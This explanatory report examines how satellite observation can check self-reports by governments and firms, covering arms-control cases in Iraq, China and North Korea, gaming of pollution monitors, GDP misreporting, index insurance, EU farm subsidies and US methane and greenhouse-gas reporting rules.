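The best-known misuse of satellite evidence came before the invasion of Iraq. In December 2002, at the UN Security Council's demand, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that denied having any banned weapons. The US government called it false. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite images of Iraqi sites. In an image of a munitions depot at Taji, he pointed to a truck and called it a decontamination vehicle, which would be needed if a chemical weapon leaked. The truck was gone in a later image, and he presented this as evidence that Iraq had cleaned up before inspectors arrived.

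Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council nine days later that the movement of munitions at the site could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The images were genuine, but the analysts misread them. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the analysts had relied heavily on a type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, although such trucks had other uses. The commission also found that some of the apparent increase in activity appeared only because satellites were photographing the sites more often. If a truck is at a depot one day in five, ten images will show it about twice and thirty images about six times, even though activity there has not changed.

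A neutral member of the Security Council had little chance of finding these errors. The government that collected the images was arguing for war, chose which ones to show, and kept the rest of its evidence secret. By contrast, outsiders could examine the documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The United States gave them to the IAEA, which told the Council in March 2003 that they were not authentic.

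Outside researchers found China's new missile silos in 2021 with evidence that others could check. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) describes how his colleague Hans Kristensen at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, found a short military video from Chinese state media and matched features in it to commercial satellite images. This led him to a previously unknown training area where China was building silos under inflatable domes. The domes kept off the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were easy to recognise. Within a month, several researchers had used them to find three more fields across northern China, with room for 320 silos.

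China had not declared the silos, and no treaty required it to. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were wind farms, but anyone with access to commercial images could check the same coordinates for themselves. US Strategic Command, which had its own secret images, soon confirmed the discovery. Private researchers and a government had therefore reached the same conclusion from separate sources, so a sceptic did not have to rely on either alone.

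The images were still much better evidence of construction than of weapons. They showed 320 silos but not how many contained missiles, so multiplying the number of silos by the number of warheads a missile can carry would have given only an upper limit. Estimates of warheads usually need other sources, such as budgets and official disclosures. In 2010 Kristensen and another colleague used such sources to estimate that the United States had 5,100 warheads, just before its government published the true number, 5,113. That result is encouraging, but it is a single case from an unusually open country.

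Public images also make it easier to publish bad analysis. Korda warns that researchers without proper training could spread false claims, and says analysts need years to learn what to look for. Critics of a false claim can at least examine the same images.

### Withheld and forged images

Public access to satellite images depends on the companies that own the satellites. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out that these companies have no obligation to release images promptly. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs, which operates about 200 satellites, announced that it would withhold images of some areas in the Middle East for 14 days. That delay hardly matters for spotting a silo that takes a year to build, but it matters a great deal if someone is moving uranium by lorry. The IAEA's reports on Iran repeatedly cite commercially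 available images, so such decisions could affect inspectors as well as journalists.

Governments can restrict images too. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. But neither the United States nor any one company has a monopoly on satellite images. Another supplier may photograph the same place, so a verification system that buys from companies in several countries is harder to shut out. Public images can also contradict the government of the country where the supplier is based. Scientific American notes that *The New York Times* used satellite images to confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian elementary school by mistake.

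Satellite images can also be forged. In July 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that it said implicated Ukrainian forces. Outside researchers compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded that the ministry had given false dates, and a later forensic analysis found signs of digital alteration. AI has since made convincing fakes easier to produce. The most useful defence is a second image of the same place from an unrelated supplier, because a forger would then have to falsify both images.

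A second image is less useful against a decoy than against an altered picture, because the decoy is physically there. Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable or wooden military equipment, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways. Two cameras may record the same fake aircraft, and their agreement would prove only that neither picture had been altered. An instrument that measures something else, such as radar, can help. Paint on concrete has no height, so it doesn't reflect radar as an aircraft does.

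### A declaration that can be proved false

Baker argued that even when satellites are useful, it is worth asking for declarations from a government that is likely to lie, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove and a verifier only has to find something that the declaration rules out. That works only if the declaration is specific enough to test. When the bombing began in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had adopted "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Iran gave no quantity or location, so no inspection or satellite image could contradict its statement.

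In May 1992, under its new safeguards agreement, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and collected samples of plutonium and waste, which laboratories then dated.

The dating works because separation removes nearly all the americium from plutonium. Afterwards, the plutonium-241 in it decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Roughly 5 per cent has decayed after one year, 9 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 therefore shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, the samples should have been about the same age. Instead, they pointed to several operations over about three years. The plutonium that North Korea presented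 also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from separating it.

These results were damaging because they contradicted North Korea's declaration that it had separated 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Separating plutonium did not violate its agreement as long as it reported the material and allowed inspections. Without that declaration, evidence of several operations would have raised questions but would not have exposed a contradiction.

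American satellite images then showed two sites near the plant that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and the United States allowed the IAEA to show them to its member governments in February 1993. The agency asked to inspect both sites, but North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The images could show that someone had buried or covered something at the sites, but inspectors would have needed samples to identify it.

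The case supports Baker's argument, with important limits. Inspectors disproved the declaration with samples from inside a plant, which they could enter because North Korea had declared it and agreed to inspections. If North Korea had filed the same figures but kept everyone out, satellites could not have dated the plutonium. Even after disproving the declaration, the IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992, and outside estimates ranged from very little to enough for one or two bombs. Exposure also did not restore compliance, as North Korea responded by restricting access further.

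Iraq's 2002 declaration posed the opposite problem. Its central claim, that the country had no banned weapons, turned out to be true, but Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and could not document everything it had destroyed. No number of clean inspections can fully prove that a declaration is complete, though a single contrary sample can prove it false. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for less than four months, and were asking for more time, when the invasion began.

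## Reporters with a motive: misreporting and behaviour under observation

A factory can have a reason to file a false report, even though it has less at stake than a state hiding a weapons programme. If it pays a charge on each tonne of methane it emits, it saves money by reporting fewer tonnes. A strategic reporter is one who gains if others believe a particular figure, whether too high or too low. Such reporters adapt to what they think an observer can detect, by changing the report or by changing what they do while the observer is watching.

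### When lying pays

In the simplest economic model, a reporter weighs the gain from a lie against its expected cost. It tells the truth when:

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from lying

The penalty is everything the reporter loses if caught, including any charges it had avoided. Suppose a factory pays a charge of $1,000 per tonne and leaves 1,000 tonnes out of its report, which saves it $1 million. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out, the penalty must be at least $4 million to offset that saving. If satellite data raise the chance to one in two, $2 million is enough.

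The model assumes that the factory knows the odds and cares only about the average outcome. Real managers may misjudge the risk, and many would report honestly even if nobody checked. Penalties are also limited in practice, since a company worth $2 million cannot pay $4 million. Once a regulator reaches that limit, it can deter larger lies only by detecting more of them.

The same reasoning explains the saving in enforcement costs that Kaplow and Shavell found. In the earlier example, a violator could either pay $10,000 or face a one-in-ten risk of a $100,000 fine. If 200 out of 1,000 plants break the rule and there is no self-reporting, the regulator must inspect 100 plants to keep the risk at one in ten. If all 200 violators report themselves, it only has to inspect a tenth of the other 800, or 80 plants, and any violator that stayed silent would still face the same risk.

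Better detection improves these terms. If satellites raise the chance of detecting an unreported violation to 30 per cent, the regulator can keep the $10,000 payment and cut the fine to about $33,000. Or it can keep the $100,000 fine and charge $30,000 for a reported violation, which deters more violations. Either way, the plants still file the reports, and the satellites give them a financial reason to be truthful.

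### Which reports to check

Checking is expensive, so a regulator has to choose which reports to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed a similar problem in finance. An investor funds a firm's project, but only the firm knows what the project earned unless someone pays for an audit. Townsend found that, if the two sides must decide in advance which results to audit, the best contract has the firm pay a fixed amount when the project does well and undergo an audit only when it reports a poor result. Ordinary debt works much like this, with bankruptcy proceedings as the audit.

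Suppose the fixed payment is $100. A firm that earned $150 gains nothing by claiming it earned $120, because it owes $100 either way. The investor therefore has no reason to check. A firm that claims to have earned only $60 is asking to pay less, so the investor audits it. If the payment varied among reports the investor didn't audit, the firm would always choose the report with the lowest payment.

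Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. Under a methane charge, the regulator would be more likely to check a factory the lower its report. Suppose a type of factory can emit at most 3,000 tonnes a year, the charge is $1,000 per tonne and the penalty is $4 million. A factory that reports 3,000 tonnes cannot be hiding anything. One that reports 2,000 could be saving up to $1 million, so the regulator must check it with a probability of 25 per cent. The probability must be 50 per cent for a report of 1,000 tonnes and 75 per cent for a report of zero. A regulator that checked every factory at the same rate would have to use 75 per cent for all of them.

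This approach places the heaviest burden on factories that really are clean. Satellite readings could reduce that burden by letting the regulator concentrate on reports that are low compared with what the satellite measured. But Townsend assumed that an audit reveals the truth without error, and satellite readings contain errors.

### How large a lie is safe

Suppose a factory's true emissions are 100 units and the satellite's readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 30. The regulator flags a report if the reading exceeds it by more than 60, or two standard deviations. If the factory honestly reports 100, only a reading above 160 triggers a flag, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. If it reports 70, a reading above 130 triggers a flag, and the chance rises to 16 per cent. If it reports 40, any reading above the true value of 100 triggers a flag, so the chance is 50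 per cent.

Averaging four independent readings halves the error to 15. The regulator can then set the flag at 30 without flagging any more honest reports.

| Factory understates by | Chance of a flag: one reading, flag at 60 | Chance of a flag: four readings, flag at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 30 | 16% | 50% |
| 60 | 50% | 98% |

These probabilities can go into the incentive condition if we assume that every flag leads to an inspection that reveals the truth, and that a factory caught lying loses 150 times the charge on one unit. With one reading, a factory that understates by 60 units saves the charge on 60 units but loses, on average, the charge on 75. Understating by 30 units is profitable, because the average loss is only the charge on about 24. The most profitable lie is about 25 units, which is smaller than the sensor's typical error. With four readings, no understatement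 is profitable.

With a single reading, the penalty would have to be about 225 times the charge on one unit to deter every understatement. Taking four readings halves the sensor's error, which halves the required penalty to about 112 times the charge. For any given penalty, the error determines how much a reporter can safely understate.

A flag does not prove that a report is false. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 such factories understate by 60 units and the rest report honestly. With one reading each, the regulator flags about 25 of the 50 and about 22 of the honest factories. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch about 42 of the 50 but would also flag about 150 honest factories. Fining every flagged factory would be unfair at either threshold, so the regulator needs a way to inspect them.

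Reporters can also exploit what they know about the check. If they learn that a satellite's readings are typically 20 units too low, they can understate by 60 with only a 25 per cent chance of a flag. If the regulator publishes the reading before reports are due, a factory with a reading of 90 could report 31 and be certain of avoiding a flag. The regulator should therefore collect reports before it publishes readings. Where anyone can download the satellite data, the regulator needs some other evidence that the factory cannot see in advance, such as a surprise inspection.

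### Power stations and city air in China

In July 2014 China lowered the limit on sulphur dioxide in chimney gas from existing coal power stations. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most regions and to 50 in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and densely populated. Many stations had monitors that automatically uploaded hourly readings to a public website. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared those readings with data from a NASA satellite instrument that measures sulphur dioxide in the air.

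They had monitor data for 256 stations in four provinces. A satellite reading covers everything within about 35 kilometres of a station, so for the comparison they used 35 stations that each had at least half of the generating capacity in their area. They estimated how much each measure changed around the deadline, allowing for season, weather and differences between stations. The table converts their results from logarithms to percentages.

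| | New limit (mg/m³) | Fall in reported concentration | Fall in satellite measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | 28% | 19% |
| Key regions | 50 | 40% | None |

Sulphur dioxide levels in the stations' reports and in the satellite data need not fall by the same amount, because the satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from other sources. When Karplus and colleagues kept only stations with at least 70 per cent of local capacity, the two measures fell by almost the same amount outside the key regions. In the key regions, the stations reported the largest improvement, but the satellite data showed none.

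The key-region result suggests that some stations falsified or selectively omitted readings, but it rests on only 190 monthly observations, which implies about seven stations, compared with 711 observations elsewhere. The 95 per cent range for the reported fall is about 4 to 62 per cent, and the satellite data are compatible with a fall of up to about 18 per cent, so the two ranges overlap. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that nearby factories had increased their emissions and hidden a real improvement. They could not rule out that stations had shifted production to dirtier units without monitors, in which case the reported readings might have been true.

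Gaps in the data also looked suspicious. Stations sometimes stopped reporting readings, for 19 days on average, and said their pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions, reported compliance after the deadline was much better once the readings resumed, but elsewhere it hardly changed.

The penalties gave stations a reason to falsify their data, because China had historically punished falsification less severely than exceeding the limit. A station that could not meet the limit would save money by falsifying, even if it was certain to be caught, as long as it then paid only the smaller fine. Still, many stations reported violations. After the deadline, about half of the hourly readings from the key regions were above the new limit.

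City governments in China had a similar motive, because local officials could improve their chances of promotion by meeting air quality targets. Their own environmental bureaus collected the data and passed them to the central government without outside validation. In late 2012, the central government began connecting city monitoring stations to a system that sent it the readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the exact date of the change in each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, to test whether the cities had previously reported honestly.

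Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level afterwards, as soon as reporting became automatic. The instruments that measured PM10 had not changed, and a satellite measure of particles in the air showed no jump. Greenstone and colleagues also found that stricter rules on missing data could not explain the increase.

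PM10 determined a city's official air pollution score more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had little to gain from understating other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Among the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could analyse separately, 33 had a statistically significant jump in reported PM10. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air were more likely to have understated PM10.

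The satellite data were too coarse to replace the city stations, but they showed that the air had not suddenly become dirtier on the day the system changed. The more accurate figures came from the same ground instruments after city officials no longer controlled the data.

### Behaving well on the monitored day

A reporter can also submit true measurements that give a false impression. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep particle pollution below national limits. The EPA allows many sites to monitor only every sixth day because this costs about $21,000 a year per site, while daily monitoring costs about $41,000. It also publishes the monitoring dates in advance.

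*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on days when ground monitors were on with days when they were off. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitors were running. Around sites that measured every sixth day, it detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a six-day monitor was retired. The monitoring schedule is probably the cause, since it is hard to think of anything else that would follow a six-day cycle.

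The gap averaged only 1.6 per cent, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it was over 7 per cent when a county had recently come close to the limit and nearly zero when its air had been clean. If a gap of 7 per cent lasted all year and pollution at ground level followed the same pattern, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 14.6, which is under the limit of 15 that applied at the time.

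The EPA judges counties rather than individual factories, so some coordination seems likely. Zou examined public warnings in 346 cities and metropolitan areas that asked residents to reduce polluting activities. Local governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue them on monitored days. The warnings are legal and probably improve the air that day, but they also make the monitored days unrepresentative.

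Switching off the monitor is a cruder way to get the same result. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared gaps in monitoring data with local governments' own pollution alerts to test whether the governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. They found that a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 per cent fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator that averages only the available readings rewards this behaviour. It could instead fill the gaps with satellite estimates or, more severely, count each unexplained gap as a violation.

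States adapt to satellites in much the same way. In 1995 American satellites detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test in India, and the US government pressed India not to carry it out. American intelligence then failed to predict India's nuclear tests of May 1998. According to later accounts, the Indian teams had taken the satellites' schedules into account and made the site look as normal as possible. India had no treaty obligation to declare the preparations, so this was concealment rather than misreporting. The American protest in 1995 had shown India what the satellites could see, which is a risk whenever one government confronts another with images.

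### Where the misconduct moves

Observing only part of an activity discourages misconduct in that part but not in the rest. Suppose a factory can cut its daytime emissions by a tonne for $800, or hold the gas back and release it after dark for $100. If the emissions charge is based on readings from a single satellite that passes in the morning, the factory will release the gas at night. The regulator's data will show a fall in emissions even though the total has not changed.

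A reporter can shift the misconduct to whatever the observer measures least well:

- from monitored units to others on the same site, as may have happened at the Chinese power stations;
- from monitored days or hours to unmonitored ones;
- from a gas the satellite can detect to one it cannot;
- from large, visible sources to many small ones below the detection limit;
- from the physical activity to the paperwork, for example by assigning emissions to a subsidiary that the rule exempts.

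A less precise measurement of the total may be more useful than a better sensor for the part already observed. The better sensor would not help in any of these cases and could make them worse, because it would increase the reward for moving activity out of view. A factory that vents methane at night can escape detection by a morning satellite, but it still raises the average methane concentration downwind. A ground station there could show that emissions in the area had not fallen, although it might not identify the factory.

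Monitoring does not always shift pollution to other places or times, though. Zou found that the gap between monitored and unmonitored days came from lower pollution on monitored days, with no evidence that polluters made up for it later. They seem to have cut back briefly on those days and otherwise carried on as usual. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of newly introduced air pollution monitors in China, found a more lasting benefit. Officials took more action against local firms and targeted it better, and total pollution fell. To tell whether pollution has fallen or only moved, a regulator also needs some measure of the places and times that its main instrument misses.

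### Lies in the other direction

Some reporters gain from high figures, although most environmental checks are designed for reporters who want low ones. A company that earns credits for cutting its emissions benefits from overstating its starting emissions, and a fishing fleet benefits from overstating past catches if its quota depends on them. A government may want its economy to look stronger than it is. AI developers can have reasons to over-report or under-report.

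The flag described earlier would miss all of these, because it is triggered only when the reading exceeds the report by more than 60. If true emissions are 100 and the company reports 160, a flag would require a reading above 220, which practically never happens. A regulator could flag large differences in both directions, but at a threshold of 60 that would double the share of honest reports it flags. Keeping that share at 2 per cent would mean raising the threshold to about 68, which would reduce the chance of catching an understatement of 60 with one reading from 50 to 39 per cent. A regulator would therefore benefit from working out which way a reporter is likely to lie before designing the check.

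Economic growth is one of the best-studied cases of overstatement. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official figures for gross domestic product (GDP, total economic output) with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and autocracies reported higher growth than democracies for the same increase in light. Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, reporting 2.7 per cent, for example, when true growth is 2 per cent. If a government did that every year for 21 years, its official GDP would be about 15 per cent too high by the end.

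Autocracies differ from democracies in other ways that could affect how much light an economy produces, such as their industries or access to electricity. In an early draft of the study, Martinez tested these explanations and found that they could not account for the gap. The timing also points to manipulation, since the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid.

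Aid can reverse a government's motive for misreporting its income. While a country has to be poor to qualify, overstating its income could cost it money. That restraint disappears once it no longer qualifies. beSpacific's *Visualizing Economic Growth in Dictatorships*, which reposts a press summary of the research, reports that the mismatch appeared only after countries had become too rich for some types of aid. A check designed for one period could therefore test for the wrong kind of misreporting in the next.

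The method is limited as a check on any particular country because it finds an average difference between groups, and one country's lights may grow slowly for reasons other than misreporting. It also uses the figures of democracies as its standard, so if every government overstated growth to the same degree, the comparison would not detect it. Night lights are a good check partly because governments have had no reason to manipulate them, but a government could leave more lights on if lenders began to set interest rates by them.

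Overstatement and understatement also call for different evidence. A regulator can disprove a low figure by finding something the reporter left out, such as a second storage tank. To disprove a high figure, it has to show that something the reporter claimed is missing, and an image without it can show this only if the thing would be hard to overlook. A reporter who wants to look bigger can also build a decoy. An empty hall with a few working fans on the roof costs much less than a hall full of machines, and the two may look alike from above.

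## Laws that use observation in place of reports

Insurers, like regulators, often depend on reports from people who gain by exaggerating. A herder who has lost four cows can claim for eight, and sending someone across northern Kenya to count the carcasses may cost more than the cows were worth. Some insurers have therefore stopped asking for reports of losses. Regulators have rarely done the same. Laws that introduce satellites usually use them to replace an inspector's visit or add a new check, while still requiring the report.

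### Insurance without a claim

Index insurance pays according to an index, such as rainfall or the greenness of pasture, instead of the loss itself. When the index for an area falls below a level set in the contract, every policyholder there gets a payment.

Satellites can measure greenness because healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light. Analysts combine the two in the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI):

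NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Pasture that reflects 40 per cent of near-infrared light and 10 per cent of red light has an index of 0.6. If the rains fail and the figures change to 30 and 20 per cent, the index drops to 0.2.

The International Livestock Research Institute and its partners began selling livestock insurance based on NDVI, a satellite index of vegetation, in Marsabit, northern Kenya, in 2010. A statistical model used the index to predict the share of animals in an area that would die, and the policy paid out if the prediction exceeded 15 per cent. The government's Kenya Livestock Insurance Program, launched in 2015, instead compared each season's vegetation with past seasons in the same area and paid when the season ranked among the worst fifth, so that herders could buy fodder while their animals were still alive. The government paid the premiums for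 up to five cows or the equivalent per household. In early 2017, after the rains failed, about 12,000 households received a total of 214 million shillings (about $2.1 million), or roughly 17,800 shillings each.

Those households had to register, so that the insurer knew whom to pay and which area's index applied, but they did not have to report dead animals. Exaggerating losses became pointless, because a herder who claimed to have lost eight cows would get the same payment as one who claimed to have lost none. Herders also still had a reason to save their animals, since a surviving cow did not reduce the payment.

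The drawback of this arrangement is basis risk, the risk that the payment does not match the loss. Suppose a drought triggers a payment of 18,000 shillings to each of two households. One had moved its herd to better pasture and lost nothing, while the other lost cows worth 100,000 shillings. The following year, a third household loses half its herd to disease but receives nothing because the pasture is green.

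Basis risk in Marsabit was large. In a 2016 study, the economists Nathaniel Jensen, Christopher Barrett and Andrew Mude found that insured households still carried an average of 69 per cent of their original risk from heavy livestock losses. Some of the remaining risk came from errors in the index, and some from losses that hit one household but not its neighbours, which no area-wide index can capture. To measure this risk, the researchers had to ask households how many animals they had lost, so testing the index still required self-reports, although the households' answers did not affect any payment.

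A wrong assumption in a model can affect a whole country. Malawi's government bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that estimates the effects of drought from satellite rainfall data. The agency's model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, too few to trigger a payment, but more than six million needed food aid. Investigators on the ground found that many farmers had planted a faster-maturing maize than the model assumed. The agency corrected the model and paid about $8 million, months late.

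Index insurance works as a substitute for reports partly because buyers can decline it if they find the basis risk too high, whereas a factory cannot opt out of a pollution charge. If a regulator charged every factory in a district based on the average methane level above the district, a clean factory would pay for its neighbours' leaks, and no factory would gain much by repairing its own.

### Farm subsidies in the European Union

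The European Union (EU) pays many farm subsidies by the hectare, so a farmer can gain by claiming land that he doesn't farm or a crop that he didn't plant. National paying agencies traditionally checked about 5 per cent of applicants each year, by visiting their farms or studying detailed images. In 2018 the European Commission allowed agencies to use the EU's Sentinel satellites instead to monitor all the claims under a scheme, and an Italian agency first tried this in the province of Foggia. Since 2023, EU law has required every member state to run an area monitoring system of this kind.

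A rule that a meadow must be mown by a certain date shows how the system works:

1. The farmer files a claim, with the boundaries of the meadow drawn on a digital map.
2. Software follows the meadow's greenness through the season and looks for the sudden drop that mowing causes.
3. If the drop appears in time, the agency accepts that part of the claim without a visit.
4. If the images are unclear, the agency can ask the farmer for a photograph stamped with its location and date, or send an inspector.
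5. If the meadow seems not to have been mown, the agency can warn the farmer, who may still be able to mow it or correct the claim.

The main change in farmers' duties is that they now have to receive an inspector only in doubtful cases. They must still submit claims, and monitoring makes false ones much riskier. An agency that checks 5 per cent of claims needs a penalty of 20 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable, but if monitoring catches 80 per cent of false claims, 1.25 times the gain is enough.

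The European Court of Auditors' 2020 report *Using new imaging technologies to monitor the Common Agricultural Policy* found that the change was progressing steadily overall but more slowly for environmental and climate rules. Paying agencies hesitated because they needed new computer systems and worried that the Commission might later dispute their decisions. Small plots were also hard to monitor. A square field of half a hectare covers about 50 of Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels, but a strip 10 metres wide may not contain one whole pixel.

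Claims would still be necessary even with better images, because a satellite can show that wheat is growing in a field but not who has the right to farm it. In a 2022 report on fraud, the Court of Auditors described people who obtained land through forged documents or coercion and then claimed subsidies for it. The crops on such land may be exactly as declared. Farmers also use the claim to state which subsidies they want, and it makes a named person liable if it is false. EU law lets member states fill in claims automatically from official databases, which reduces paperwork but relies on the state's records of who farms the land.

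### Methane alerts in America and Europe

The US super-emitter programme, which the EPA adopted in March 2024, lets private groups report methane leaks they detect remotely. *EPA's Super Emitter Program* (Marsh, 2024) defines a super-emitter event as a release of more than 100 kilograms an hour, measured by an EPA-approved remote method. The group that finds the release must hold an EPA certificate and, according to the EPA, notify the agency within 15 days of detecting it. The EPA checks the notification for gaps and errors and passes it to the operator, who must investigate, report the findings and, where certain rules apply, stop the leak.

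The certified group names the operators of any oil and gas sites within 50 metres of the leak, if it can find them in sources such as state databases. The EPA publishes an attribution once the operator has confirmed it in a response. In the earlier example of two wells 40 metres apart, a notification could name both owners, and their replies would have to settle which well was leaking.

The threshold of 100 kilograms an hour is well below what EMIT can reliably detect. Even with a more sensitive instrument, a reading just over 100 does not show that the leak exceeds the threshold. The EPA's *Super Emitter Program Form Logic* includes a check that the leak is above the threshold. If a reading has a typical error of 30 per cent, it must be about 260 kilograms an hour for the EPA to be 98 per cent sure that the true rate is above 100. Aircraft fly closer to the ground and can find smaller leaks.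 The EPA's *Third-Party Certifications* lists one approved applicant, the non-profit Carbon Mapper, which applied in November 2024 to use airborne instruments.

Under this programme, operators still had to look for leaks and file all their usual reports. An outside detection also required them to investigate and reply, much as the UN alert triggered an inquiry in Chubut.

The programme has hardly operated. According to Marsh, the EPA had sent no notifications by October 2024. In July 2025 the agency postponed the programme to 22 January 2027, according to its *Methane Super Emitter Data Explorer*. In October 2026 it proposed abolishing the programme. KJZZ's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026) reports that President Trump told a rally he was "officially terminating" the methane rules, but a proposal doesn't change the law. The EPA is taking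 comments until 16 December 2026.

The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns and argues that operators already get timely information about large leaks in other ways. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations* (2026) adds that the agency doubts whether the alerts would lead to useful action, because there is little evidence about the nature and duration of such events. That doubt has some basis, since a single flight cannot show how long a leak lasted. But an inspector sent to the site often could, which is why the programme required operators to investigate. The EPA also argues that its other rules should prevent most large leaks, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EPA’s Second OOOOb/c Proposal* (2026) points out that the agency may weaken some of those rules in the same proposal.

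If the EPA abolishes the programme, operators will still have to find, repair and report leaks, so self-reporting would continue without the independent check. The courts could still strike down the EPA's postponement, which could bring back the original deadlines at short notice. Duane Morris' *EPA's Second Round Of Methane Rollbacks* (2026) reports that appeal judges sounded sceptical of the EPA's reasons for the postponement at a hearing on 14 October.

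The EU Methane Regulation, in force since August 2024, relies more on reports. Companies that produce oil, gas or coal in the EU must report their methane emissions every year, and an independent verifier must check the figures. Oil and gas companies must also move in stages from standard emission factors to measurements of individual sources, and then compare those with measurements of the whole site. That comparison addresses the problem Alvarez and colleagues identified, that adding up emissions from individual components misses abnormal leaks.

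The regulation gives satellites a larger role outside the EU, where the Commission cannot compel companies to report. It instructs the Commission to build a global monitoring tool that uses satellite data, and a rapid-reaction mechanism for very large leaks. It also requires some reporting outside the EU. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, importers must show from January 2027 that the producers behind their new contracts measure, report and verify methane to an equivalent standard. In 2025 the US government pressed the EU to exempt American oil and gas.

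### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The US government is considering whether to end most of the greenhouse gas reporting it requires, which would test whether satellites can replace the reports. Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, about 8,200 facilities, fuel and gas suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites file a report each year. Most must report because they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Jenks and Dewey (2025) say in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting* that the programme covers roughly 85 to 90 per cent of US emissions.

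In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement for 46 of the 47 categories of reporter. In the remaining category, oil and gas, it would end reporting by local gas distributors and suspend it for everyone else until 2034. The agency has yet to issue a final rule, although Taft and others wrote at the time of the proposal that it had ended the collection.

Companies were originally due to report their 2025 emissions by 31 March 2026. The EPA first moved that deadline to 30 October and then, on 14 October, to 10 March 2027. According to National Law Review (2026), the agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its electronic reporting system would not be ready. It made the second change without first inviting comments. On 22 October two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project, challenged the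 extension in the federal appeals court in Washington. Reports on 2026 emissions are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the new deadline for 2025. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, indicated in October that the agency had not decided what a final rule would cover.

### What the reports contain

A satellite could at best replace part of what companies file. The table lists some of what it could not replace, largely as Jenks and Dewey describe it.

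| What companies report | What it is used for | Why a satellite cannot supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions that will result when customers burn the fuel a supplier sells | Tracking emissions from fuel | Customers burn it in many places, long after the sale |
| The method behind each emissions figure | Comparing companies and checking the figure | It exists only in the company's records |
| Carbon dioxide injected underground | Tax credits for carbon storage | The gas goes from a pipe into rock |
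| Production of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases | Limits that tighten over time | The gas leaves the factory in closed containers |

The tax credit for carbon storage is worth up to $85 a tonne, which gives companies a reason to overstate how much they inject. A satellite might detect a large leak at the surface, but it could not show whether a company had injected a million tonnes or 800,000, a difference worth up to $17 million. To claim the credit, a company must report the gas through the programme and have the EPA approve its plan for monitoring the site. *Beyond Climate Policy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this the only federally recognised way to claim the credit.

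A reporting rule also needs enforcement. In 2020 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration told Congress that companies had claimed about $1 billion of these credits over the previous decade, nearly $900 million of it without complying with the EPA's monitoring requirements. The inspector general could identify the noncompliant claims because the law required an approved plan and the EPA had a record of which companies had one.

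### The EPA's case and the objections

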